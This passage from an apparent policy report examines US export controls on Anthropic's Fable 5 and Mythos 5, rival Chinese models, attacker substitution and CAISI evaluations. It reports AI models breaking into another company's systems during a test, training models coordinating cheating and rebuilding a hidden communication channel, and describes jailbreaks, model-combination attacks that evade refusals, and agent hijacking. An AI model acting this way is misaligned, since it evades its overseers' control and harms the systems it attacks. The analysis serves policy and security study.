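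But these comparisons were with Opus 4.8, the weaker model that now answers when Fable 5's safeguards block a request. GLM-5.2 was therefore evidence that China had come close to Anthropic's fallback model, not to Fable 5, which the government had restricted. A general test of command-line work is also only an indirect guide to hacking ability. When the controls ended, Tech Brew reported that a Chinese model had matched a top American one on important cybersecurity tests, which is more directly relevant.

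Estimates of the remaining gap varied. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months. According to Tech Defused, Elon Musk expected a Chinese model to match Fable 5 by the first quarter of 2027, and Tang replied that this was too long. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacked the advanced chips and the data to compete at the frontier. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thought China might have very good models it hadn't made public.

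Stamos also organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. More than 80 cybersecurity professionals had signed it by 14 June, and the total later passed 100. The letter argued that "Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the best American models", so it was dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders without a good reason.

People were now citing China for opposite conclusions. The government's fear of diversion made sense only if Chinese intelligence had no model as good. Anthropic argued in its defence that other models, later including a Chinese one, could already do what the jailbreak had revealed. The open letter said that China would soon have models as good as the best American ones.

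If China was months behind, it did not yet have a model as capable as Fable 5. By Sacks's estimate, a restriction could keep that capability from Chinese hackers for six to nine months.

But the June order's formal ban also covered cyber defenders in allied countries, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out. The shutdown that followed took the models away from American defenders too.

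### The return of the models

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, but the talks had stalled by 16 June. Lutnick made the first concession on 26 June, in a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he had evaluated the "diversion risks" and concluded that appropriate safeguards were in place. Anthropic could again provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. The list had more than 100 companies and institutions, according to a Reuters source in the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

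The version with fewer safeguards came back first, while Fable 5 stayed restricted. This order makes more sense if officials were worried about who the users were, not only what each version would do for them, because they could check a list of 100 organisations but not the general public.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but the classifier also interrupted harmless coding work more often.

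Researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That is awkward for the government, because the old safeguards were in place when it issued the order. But it doesn't show that the order was baseless, since even very strong safeguards can have a flaw, and the danger they guarded against was, by Anthropic's own account, exceptional.

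Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists the three commitments in Lutnick's final letter: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic separately promised government testers early access to some of its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

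Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change". The letter doesn't define such a change. The release of a strong new Chinese model could presumably count as one, but officials could cite it either to relax the controls or to tighten them.

None of the three commitments refers to what other models can do. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick attributed the reversal to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Several news outlets suggested that he had also worried about foreign rivals gaining ground, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* calls this analysis rather than official explanation. The government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic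 blocked behaviour that the company had described as routine and widely available. So there is little public evidence that the government changed its mind because other models could already do the same things.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said other departments had not reviewed the order and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the job of another part of the department, and cited CAISI. He didn't describe any finding CAISI had made before the order.

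The government had therefore made a halt decision without publishing a threshold finding. Outsiders couldn't tell whether officials had found a dangerous capability, a weak safeguard or an untrustworthy company, or whether they had considered Chinese models at all. Steptoe reports that Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the motive was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Lawfare was easy to suspect because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier that year in a dispute over military use of its models.

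Lutnick's later comments did little to clear this up. "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side," he said in a September interview reported in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

### What the comparison tests established

Anthropic published the results of its comparison on 30 June. It reported that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had in the Amazon report, and named three: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. For the single exploit demonstration, it reported that every model it tested could produce the same result. It named eight:

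- five of its own models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8
- two from OpenAI: GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5
- one from Moonshot: Kimi K2.7.

These tests show that the reported outputs were not unique to Fable 5. Attackers could have got them elsewhere, so switching off Fable 5 did almost nothing to keep those particular outputs from them.

Seven of the eight models are American, so the US government could have restricted those too. It couldn't simply have ordered the eighth, Kimi K2.7, off the market, so that model's result matters most to the argument about rivals.

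The tests do not rule out that the underlying model has a unique capability. A chess champion and a club player can both find a checkmate in one move, so that task cannot show which of them is stronger. Likewise, exploiting a flaw that Haiku 4.5 can also exploit is too easy a test to show what Mythos 5 can do.

Anthropic says Fable 5 offers no unique offensive capabilities because its safeguards block them, while Mythos 5 has capabilities that no other model can match. The claim about Mythos 5 was open to dispute by late June, when Axios reported that an updated OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had beaten Mythos 5 on important benchmarks. But GPT-5.5-Cyber is also an American model, and its existence didn't mean that Chinese military intelligence had anything similar.

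Whether Fable 5 was safe to release therefore depended on whether its safeguards would hold, and the comparison doesn't settle that either. A jailbreak tried only on easy tasks might also work on hard ones. To find out, testers would have to use it on a task that Mythos 5 can do and other models can't. Anthropic says the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". That is the right claim to make, but the fact that eight other models could write the same exploit doesn't prove it. Anthropic also thinks someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

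Anthropic and the government were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic was discussing the marginal risk of what the jailbreak had produced, and had good evidence about it. The government was more concerned with the capability behind the safeguards. A blind finding about that capability would have been positive, and Anthropic would have had little reason to contest it. The two sides could then have argued about how reliable the safeguards were and who should have access.

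### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic concluded from the dispute that companies and governments needed a shared way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It began working on one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early draft after Fable 5 returned. The proposed Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

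The draft, as Anthropic describes it, scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or types of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill someone needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

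The scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors can't lower that level, but they can raise it if they think the calculation understates the danger, for instance because the company has no quick way to fix the problem.

Capability gain is measured against existing tools, including other AI models. A jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0 without further scoring, however broad or easy to use it is. The June jailbreak would presumably have scored zero because, by Anthropic's account, so many other models could do the same work.

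Anthropic illustrates the idea with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that time, when no other tool could find it, would rate as serious. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw today, the capability gain would be zero, because every scanner detects it. Anthropic explains that the rating changes "because the baseline moved", even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

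The scale's ratings therefore depend partly on rivals' progress. If a Chinese company released a model that could find a certain kind of flaw, the rating of a jailbreak that made an American model find such flaws could immediately drop to CJS-0.

This is sensible for the people who repair safeguards, since they may receive hundreds of reports and should start with the jailbreaks that give attackers something new. The scale is less suitable for deciding whether a model is safe to release, because a rating of zero describes only what one jailbreak adds, and the model might do more with a better one. The scale could also miss a broad technique that testers had tried only on easy tasks, since the scoring would stop before they considered its breadth. Anthropic hopes governments will use the scale too, and complains that they have no agreed standard "for when to act".

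Fable 5's safeguards already make a similar distinction. They are meant to block the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. Anthropic treats vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find as low-risk, and wants to let Fable 5 find and fix them where it can. As Chinese and other public models improve, more of Fable 5's abilities will count as low-risk. This helps defenders, but it also means a rival's progress can loosen the safeguards on an American model without any new finding about that model.

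The idea spread beyond Anthropic and its partners in the autumn. In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, had proposed a system for rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble the first three in Anthropic's draft. The system is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank software flaws.

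## Would attackers simply use the rival's model?

The claim that the danger would exist anyway depends on substitution, the extent to which an attacker denied one model could do the same harm with another. Suppose hackers would carry out 100 serious attacks a year with both an American and a Chinese model available, and 90 with only the Chinese one. Halting the American model would prevent 10 attacks a year, but it would prevent none if the Chinese model were a perfect substitute.

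In a GovAI brief of October 2025, Williams and colleagues imagined a company lowering its safeguards to match those of an equally capable competitor. They argued that the total risk of misuse would stay the same only if attackers knew about the competitor's model, could switch to it easily and gained nothing by using both together. They thought it questionable that attackers would always know about the other model or could always switch, and likely that attackers would gain something from using both. Threat reports from AI developers and security companies now give some idea of what attackers do.

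### Do attackers know about it?

A terrorist might not know which model is the most dangerous and might try the most famous one. If that model is American and has weak safeguards, the terrorist is more likely to succeed, even though a Chinese model would have helped just as much.

Hackers mostly know about Chinese models. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered the files of a hacker in Zhuhai, China, who had set up DeepSeek and four other Chinese models alongside American coding tools. Unit 42 thought the hacker was comparing products as an ordinary customer would. Businesses know about these models too. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, often in ways that are hard to track.

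Almost all of this evidence is about people who work with software every day. Someone planning a biological attack may have no reason to follow model releases, so it is less safe to assume they would know about a rival's model. An official who justifies a release by naming an equally dangerous Chinese model makes them a little more likely to know about it.

### Would they switch?

In September 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations around the world, according to Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025). The group built a system that split each attack into small technical tasks and handed them to copies of Claude, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*.

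These hackers must have known about DeepSeek. They still chose an American service, although its owner could watch what they did and eventually caught them. The most likely explanation is that Claude was better at the job. If so, the case shows that attackers will take risks to get a better model, but not that they would take the same risks if a Chinese model were just as good.

Some attackers were still choosing Claude in 2026. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop (2026), the cases include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates producing exploits. The students, at least, could easily have used a Chinese model.

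The hacker in Zhuhai, by contrast, switched to DeepSeek. OpenAI confirmed to Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 concluded that controls like these probably led the hacker to choose DeepSeek, the most permissive option.

Switching didn't bring the hacker much success. In a session in May 2026, DeepSeek looked for vulnerable systems, gave up on one type of software, researched newly published flaws and picked another target, all without further recorded instructions. It didn't fully compromise any system, and the hacker carried out the confirmed break-ins by hand, including stealing data from three organisations. But a stronger model might have failed too, because the systems DeepSeek attacked lacked the settings that its exploits needed.

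For routine work, a weaker model may be good enough. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese firm TeamT5 found Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI to do mundane tasks and develop malware. TeamT5 couldn't always identify the model, but said DeepSeek was popular because it performs well and hackers can customise it. The timing suggests that experienced hackers, who already have most of the skills they need, can manage without the best American model, though it doesn't prove that AI caused the increase.

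Price is no obstacle either. In a small test of hacking ability from the independent blog post *DeepSeek v4 thinks different*, a full run cost $3.57 with DeepSeek v4 Pro and $129.24 with Claude Opus 4.7. A ransomware analyst also points out in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that attackers who can download a model don't need to buy stolen access keys or jailbreak prompts from other criminals.

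Running a large model privately is harder because it takes powerful hardware and some expertise. An unskilled attacker may therefore depend on a hosted service, which can refuse requests and close accounts. An expert quoted in the same Axios article says attackers' skill at using AI hasn't caught up with their ambitions.

### What the threat reports miss

Threat reports probably make attackers look more attached to American models than they are. Anthropic (2026) counted 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity over one year, but nobody can make a similar count of attackers running Chinese models on their own computers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes this point in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, and adds that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid monitoring.

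Independent investigators see more kinds of model, but they mostly see careless attackers. Unit 42 learned about the hacker in Zhuhai because the hacker's AI agent accidentally put the contents of the working directory on the internet. Investigators found several other cases because attackers had left their files on open servers. These reports would not include a careful group running GLM-5.2 privately.

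The evidence therefore can't show how often attackers would substitute a rival's model. It does show that some attackers use non-American models, but it gives little support to the idea that they are indifferent between models. In Anthropic's June comparison tests, Kimi K2.7 matched what the jailbroken Fable 5 had produced, but the tests measured what the models could do, not which one a hacker would pick.

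### Do they gain by using both?

A harmful project often has some parts that are difficult but innocent and others that are easy but obviously malicious. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested what happens when an attacker gives the difficult parts to a capable model that refuses harmful requests and the malicious parts to a weaker open model that refuses very little. The attacker doesn't have to jailbreak the capable model, because it never receives a request it would refuse.

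In one experiment, the aim was to produce working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model tested, never succeeded alone, because it refused. Here are the results for the five open models, alone and combined with Opus:

| Open model | Best success rate alone | With Claude 3 Opus | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 10.0% | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
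| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% | 39.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% | 25.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% | 6.0 |

The "alone" column includes attempts in which one model did all the parts, so splitting the work doesn't explain the gains. In a second experiment, on scripts for hacking, Mixtral alone succeeded 11% of the time and Opus alone less than 2%, but together they succeeded 22% of the time. When image generators were asked for explicit pictures of people in unrealistic settings, combining models raised the success rate from 2% to 30%.

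The table suggests that a rival's model doesn't always make a domestic one less important. Opus added little to the two weakest models, which often couldn't manage even the easy part. It added a great deal to Llama 2 70B, but much less to Mixtral, which could already do a fair amount alone. Five models are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense. A Chinese model that is somewhat behind can make an American model more dangerous, because it will do the parts of a task that the American model refuses. An evaluator who took rivals into account would then have to raise their estimate of what the American model adds.

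If the Chinese model were equally good at everything and refused nothing, the attacker wouldn't need a second model. Jones and colleagues' experiment doesn't refute that, because they say the advantage comes from models having different strengths. But it does refute the looser claim that a roughly comparable rival leaves nothing for the American model to add, since two models with similar average scores may still be good at different things.

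The experiment had other limits. The tasks were artificial, and GPT-4 rather than security professionals judged success on the coding tasks. Jones and colleagues also didn't try very hard to jailbreak the capable models, and thought that better jailbreaks might beat combining models on some tasks.

Later reports show that attackers combine models outside the laboratory. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that the people OpenAI banned increasingly seemed to use several models. One probable Russian influence operation used ChatGPT to write prompts that appeared to be for another company's video generator. OpenAI's February 2026 report added that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation.

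*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes the clearest case. A Russian-speaking attacker with limited skills got into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries in about five weeks, mainly by exploiting weak passwords. The attacker used one commercial AI service to write tools and plan attacks, and a second for help moving around inside one victim's network. AWS doesn't name either service, so both could have been American.

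*Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026), from the security company Hunt.io, reports attacks on government systems in Afghanistan, Thailand and Taiwan in which DeepSeek did the reasoning and Claude Code carried out the commands. This case would be an even better match if the attackers used a Claude model, but Claude Code can run with other companies' models, so they may have been using a Chinese model inside an American program, with no Claude model involved.

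None of these cases shows how the attackers would have done with only one model, but they make it hard to assume that attackers gain nothing from a second model.

### Downloadable, hosted and secret models

A downloadable model is by far the best substitute, because its developer can't shut attackers out by closing their accounts and users can remove its safeguards. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) warned that such models let a wider range of people automate cyberattacks, and cited tests of DeepSeek-R1's offensive cyber abilities.

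A model that people can use only through its developer's website is a less dependable substitute, because the developer can tighten its rules. How much less dependable it is varies by developer. The hacker in Zhuhai used DeepSeek through the company's own service, so the company could in principle have refused the requests or closed the account.

A foreign military with its own secret model may have a perfect substitute for the one being assessed, but criminals and terrorists can't get that secret model. A secret Chinese equivalent would have weakened the US government's case for the June restrictions, but it would not have reduced the risk from a ransomware gang. The argument that China already has an equivalent is therefore incomplete until someone specifies who in China has it and who else can use it.

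An American release can also help rivals build a substitute for it, because developers can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic warns in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that copied models probably lack the original's safeguards, and that the danger multiplies if their developers publish them. Anthropic competes with these developers, so it has a reason to stress the problem. But the only case in its September report that involved Fable or Mythos-class models was distillation, as The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes.

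Distillation undermines predictions that China will have an equal model in six months whatever the United States does, because holding back the American model might delay the Chinese one. It doesn't change what an attacker can download today.

### Accidents

Substitution matters for misuse because an attacker looks for a model that will help, whereas people harmed by accident aren't looking for a dangerous model. Williams and colleagues give the examples of chatbots that offer bad health advice, worsen a user's mental illness or assist a suicide attempt. A flawed model will harm more people as more people use it.

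Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot's bad advice seriously injures one in a million users each year. A Chinese chatbot with 50 million users injures 50 of them a year. An American company then releases an equally flawed chatbot that attracts 100 million users, 20 million of whom leave the Chinese one. The two chatbots now have 130 million users between them, and 130 are injured each year. The American release has added 80 injuries a year, even though an equally flawed chatbot was already available.

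The rival still matters a little, because of the 20 million people who switched from it. If the Chinese chatbot were more than five times as dangerous as the American one, releasing the American one would prevent more injuries than it caused. An official who uses a rival's model as evidence here needs to know how many people would switch and how the accident rates compare, much more than whether the two models have the same capabilities.

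### Loss of control

A rival's model is least relevant when the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control. If an American and a Chinese model each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in this way, and the two chances are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 0.0199, or 1.99%.

The American model adds 0.99 percentage points. It would have added 1 point without the Chinese model, so the rival's existence barely changes how much the American model adds.

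The new model raises the total risk of a disaster by its own chance of causing one multiplied by the chance that the rival's model doesn't. If the Chinese model had a 50% chance of causing a disaster, an American model with a 1% chance would add half a percentage point. The argument that the danger exists anyway therefore works only if the rival's model is very likely to cause a disaster. For a government that believed this, preventing that disaster would be more urgent than approving another model.

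The chances may not be independent. If one model was partly distilled from the other, both might have the same flaw and fail in the same circumstances. If they always failed together, the chance of at least one disaster would stay at 1%, but any disaster would involve two uncontrolled models. Williams and colleagues also worry that escaped models could amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies, which could make the total risk higher than in the simple calculation.

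In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into another company's systems during a test. No criminal had chosen to use those models, so the availability of a rival's model to criminals would not have prevented the break-in. According to Musheno's CSIS guide, weeks earlier, models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate cheating, and agents rebuilt their communication channel within days after OpenAI fixed the immediate problem.

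### When a rival's model is relevant evidence

The table below shows how much less harm a halt could prevent when a rival has a comparable model. It applies only if the rival's model is in fact comparable, which an evaluator may find hard to establish.

| Danger from the domestic model | Rival's model is downloadable | Rival's model is a hosted service | Rival's model is secret and military |
|---|---|---|---|
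| Misuse by criminals or terrorists | Often a lot, unless they gain by combining models | Somewhat, depending on the service's rules | Not at all |
| Misuse by the rival state | A lot | A lot | A lot |
| Accidents among ordinary users | Only as far as users would switch | Only as far as users would switch | Not at all |
| Loss of control | Hardly at all | Hardly at all | Hardly at all |

An official who overrides a finding because of China's progress should therefore have to say which danger the finding was about. A free Chinese hacking model may be a good reason to release an American model that the evaluator found dangerous only because criminals could hack with it. If the evaluator also found that the American model tends to escape from its test environment, the Chinese model is not a reason to override that finding.

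## Can an evaluator know what rivals have?

Before an evaluator relaxes a finding because of a Chinese model, it needs to know that the model exists, has the dangerous skill in question and is available to attackers. If the model is open-weight, the evaluator can download it and run the same tests it ran on the American model. If the model is closed, the evaluator can test it only with the access the developer offers. The evaluator has to rely on spies for information about a secret model.

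The best public evidence comes from CAISI, because President Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 directed it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI began with the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. The gap between the best American model and the best DeepSeek model was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. The jailbreak figures given earlier, 94% for DeepSeek and 8% for American models, come from this evaluation.

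CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on American models. This is important to a business that uses the model, but an evaluator can learn little from it about what a criminal could do with the model.

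In December CAISI (2025) published results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model solved 93.1% of a set of competition maths problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 91.8%. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, Kimi solved 40.0% and GPT-5 solved 73.5%. An evaluator who judged China's progress from the maths scores alone would have greatly overestimated its hacking ability. The published results cover political censorship but not jailbreaks.

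By May 2026 CAISI was converting scores into a time lag. Its method comes from exam statistics. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten.

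On that scale CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260. The difference of 460 points means GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times DeepSeek's. On a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 had about a 93% chance. CAISI then looked for an older American model at DeepSeek's level and found GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

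DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months for the same model. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and two of them were not public. On one of these, a software test called PortBench, the DeepSeek model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a public test of graduate-level science, they scored 90% and 96%. Developers can train on public benchmarks, deliberately or by accident, and they choose which results to publish.

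The fullest of these evaluations is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July. It includes ExploitBench, in which a model is given 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser and must build the most powerful exploit it can from each. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the possible milestones, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. Its score was about half that of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, although Axios had reported about two weeks before the assessment that it rivalled both at carrying out tasks on its own.

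The safeguards results depended on how the testers asked. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added a public jailbreak. But it never refused on ten exploit-building tasks with no stated criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models.

Later in July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) assessed another Moonshot model, Kimi K3. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32% on ExploitBench but never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target. The best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

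The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. However, it completed the attack once in ten attempts, and an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Someone relying on the average would therefore still think Kimi K3 harmless after it had stopped being so. But one success in ten attempts gives only a very rough estimate of the success rate, and the simulated network had no defenders.

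CAISI's latest published assessment of a Chinese model, from 17 September, covers Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports CAISI's judgement that this was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The paper's own tests showed that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could in April. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

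Others have since found a similar level of skill. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It still trailed the leading models. The research group Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

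So for hacking, an evaluator can learn quite a lot about a Chinese open-weight model, often within weeks of its release.

### Where the tests run out

Biology is the biggest gap. CAISI's biological test of GLM-5.2 measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. A model that confidently described a method would score just as badly whether or not the method worked. An evaluator who wanted to relax a finding about biological weapons because of GLM-5.2 would have no published CAISI result to support doing so.

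CAISI also left each model's trained-in refusals in place when it measured capability. Someone with a copy of the parameters can remove those refusals, and the House Homeland Security Committee puts the computing cost at a few thousand dollars. Leaving them in probably made little difference to GLM-5.2's exploit score, since the model never refused that kind of work, but it could lower scores on tasks that a model is more likely to refuse.

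Small differences between scores don't mean much either. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July report and 24% in the joint report two weeks later. If a threshold lay between those two numbers, the evaluator's conclusion about China would depend on which run it used.

Independent evaluators also have to wait before they can test a model. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the parameters for two weeks while it worked on safety. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company gave GLM-5.3 a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, which put it ahead of Claude Fable 5. CAISI's assessment came out almost five weeks after the announcement. An evaluator judging Fable 5 in late August would have had little evidence of GLM-5.3's abilities beyond the claims of Z.ai, a Chinese competitor.

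Political decisions can also cut off the evidence. In June, CAISI received an instruction to pause its public reports. The assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 appeared afterwards, though, so the public could still read about Chinese models.

None of these tests covers models that Chinese companies or the Chinese military keep private. The House committee notes that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it restricts access, Americans will learn less about what the Chinese state has from the models they can download, though they could still learn what an ordinary criminal can use.

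Chinese institutions publish some evidence. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) has run a safety benchmark since April 2024 and works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. American evaluators can read the results but can't make a company submit its best model.

### Why estimates of the American lead disagree

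David Sacks's June 2026 estimate of six to nine months is one of several. Some researchers compare Chinese models with American ones, and others compare open-weight models with closed ones. These comparisons overlap because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability. In July, UK AISI estimated the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a gap of six to seven months using Epoch AI's index of hacking skill.

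The 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March and described the gap as effectively closed. Epoch AI's comparison of data centres in November gives the opposite impression, estimating that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

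| Source | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, March 2026 | Overall performance of the best models | American lead of 2.7% |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, across five fields | About 8 months behind |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Open and closed models, general capability | 4 months behind |
| Sacks, June 2026 | American and Chinese AI | 6 to 9 months behind |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 months behind |
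| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months behind |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | Two very large data centres | 7% of the computing capacity |

Much of the disagreement comes from which skill is tested. A model can match its rivals in everyday use and still be much worse at breaking into a network, as Kimi K2 Thinking's scores show. The gap also varies between hacking tasks. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old American model on short, narrow tasks, but only a seven-month-old one on long attacks.

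The size of the gap also depends on which models are compared. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with publicly released American models. Anthropic had already built Mythos Preview by then but was letting only selected partners use it, so DeepSeek's model trailed the best American one by more than the eight months CAISI published. DeepSeek may also have had a better model it hadn't released. Nobody outside these companies can say whether the gap between their unreleased models is wider or narrower than the public one.

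A country's computing power is evidence of what it can train next and how many copies of a model it can run at once. It doesn't limit what a finished model can do on a criminal's rented server, and a company short of chips can make up some of the difference by distillation. Two sites are also weak evidence of how the two countries' computing power compares.

The House committee went further in November and concluded that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in cybersecurity. It relied partly on Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which was then five months old. That gap is only a month or two from Barry's estimate, but Chinese models had reached a higher level, and anyone could now download one with roughly the skills that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview.

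The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank, recommends judging Chinese systems by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are. This is clearly right for a threshold finding, because an evaluator can't tell from a six-month lag alone whether a Chinese model can take over a hospital network. A model six months behind probably has that ability if American models gained it a year ago, but probably doesn't if they gained it last week.

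### The foreign availability test

American export law has a formal procedure for deciding whether others already have a technology. Under part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations, a company can ask the Commerce Department to lift a national security control, or to reconsider a refused licence, because foreign buyers can get the same thing elsewhere. The department has to establish four things:

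- The item comes from a source outside the United States.
- It is "available-in-fact", meaning that the country concerned makes it or can obtain it.
- It is of comparable quality, judged by its function, performance, service life and other features relevant to the control.
- There is enough of it to make the American control ineffective.

When the control is meant to hold back a country's military, "enough" means that foreign supply already meets that military's needs, so American exports would add little.

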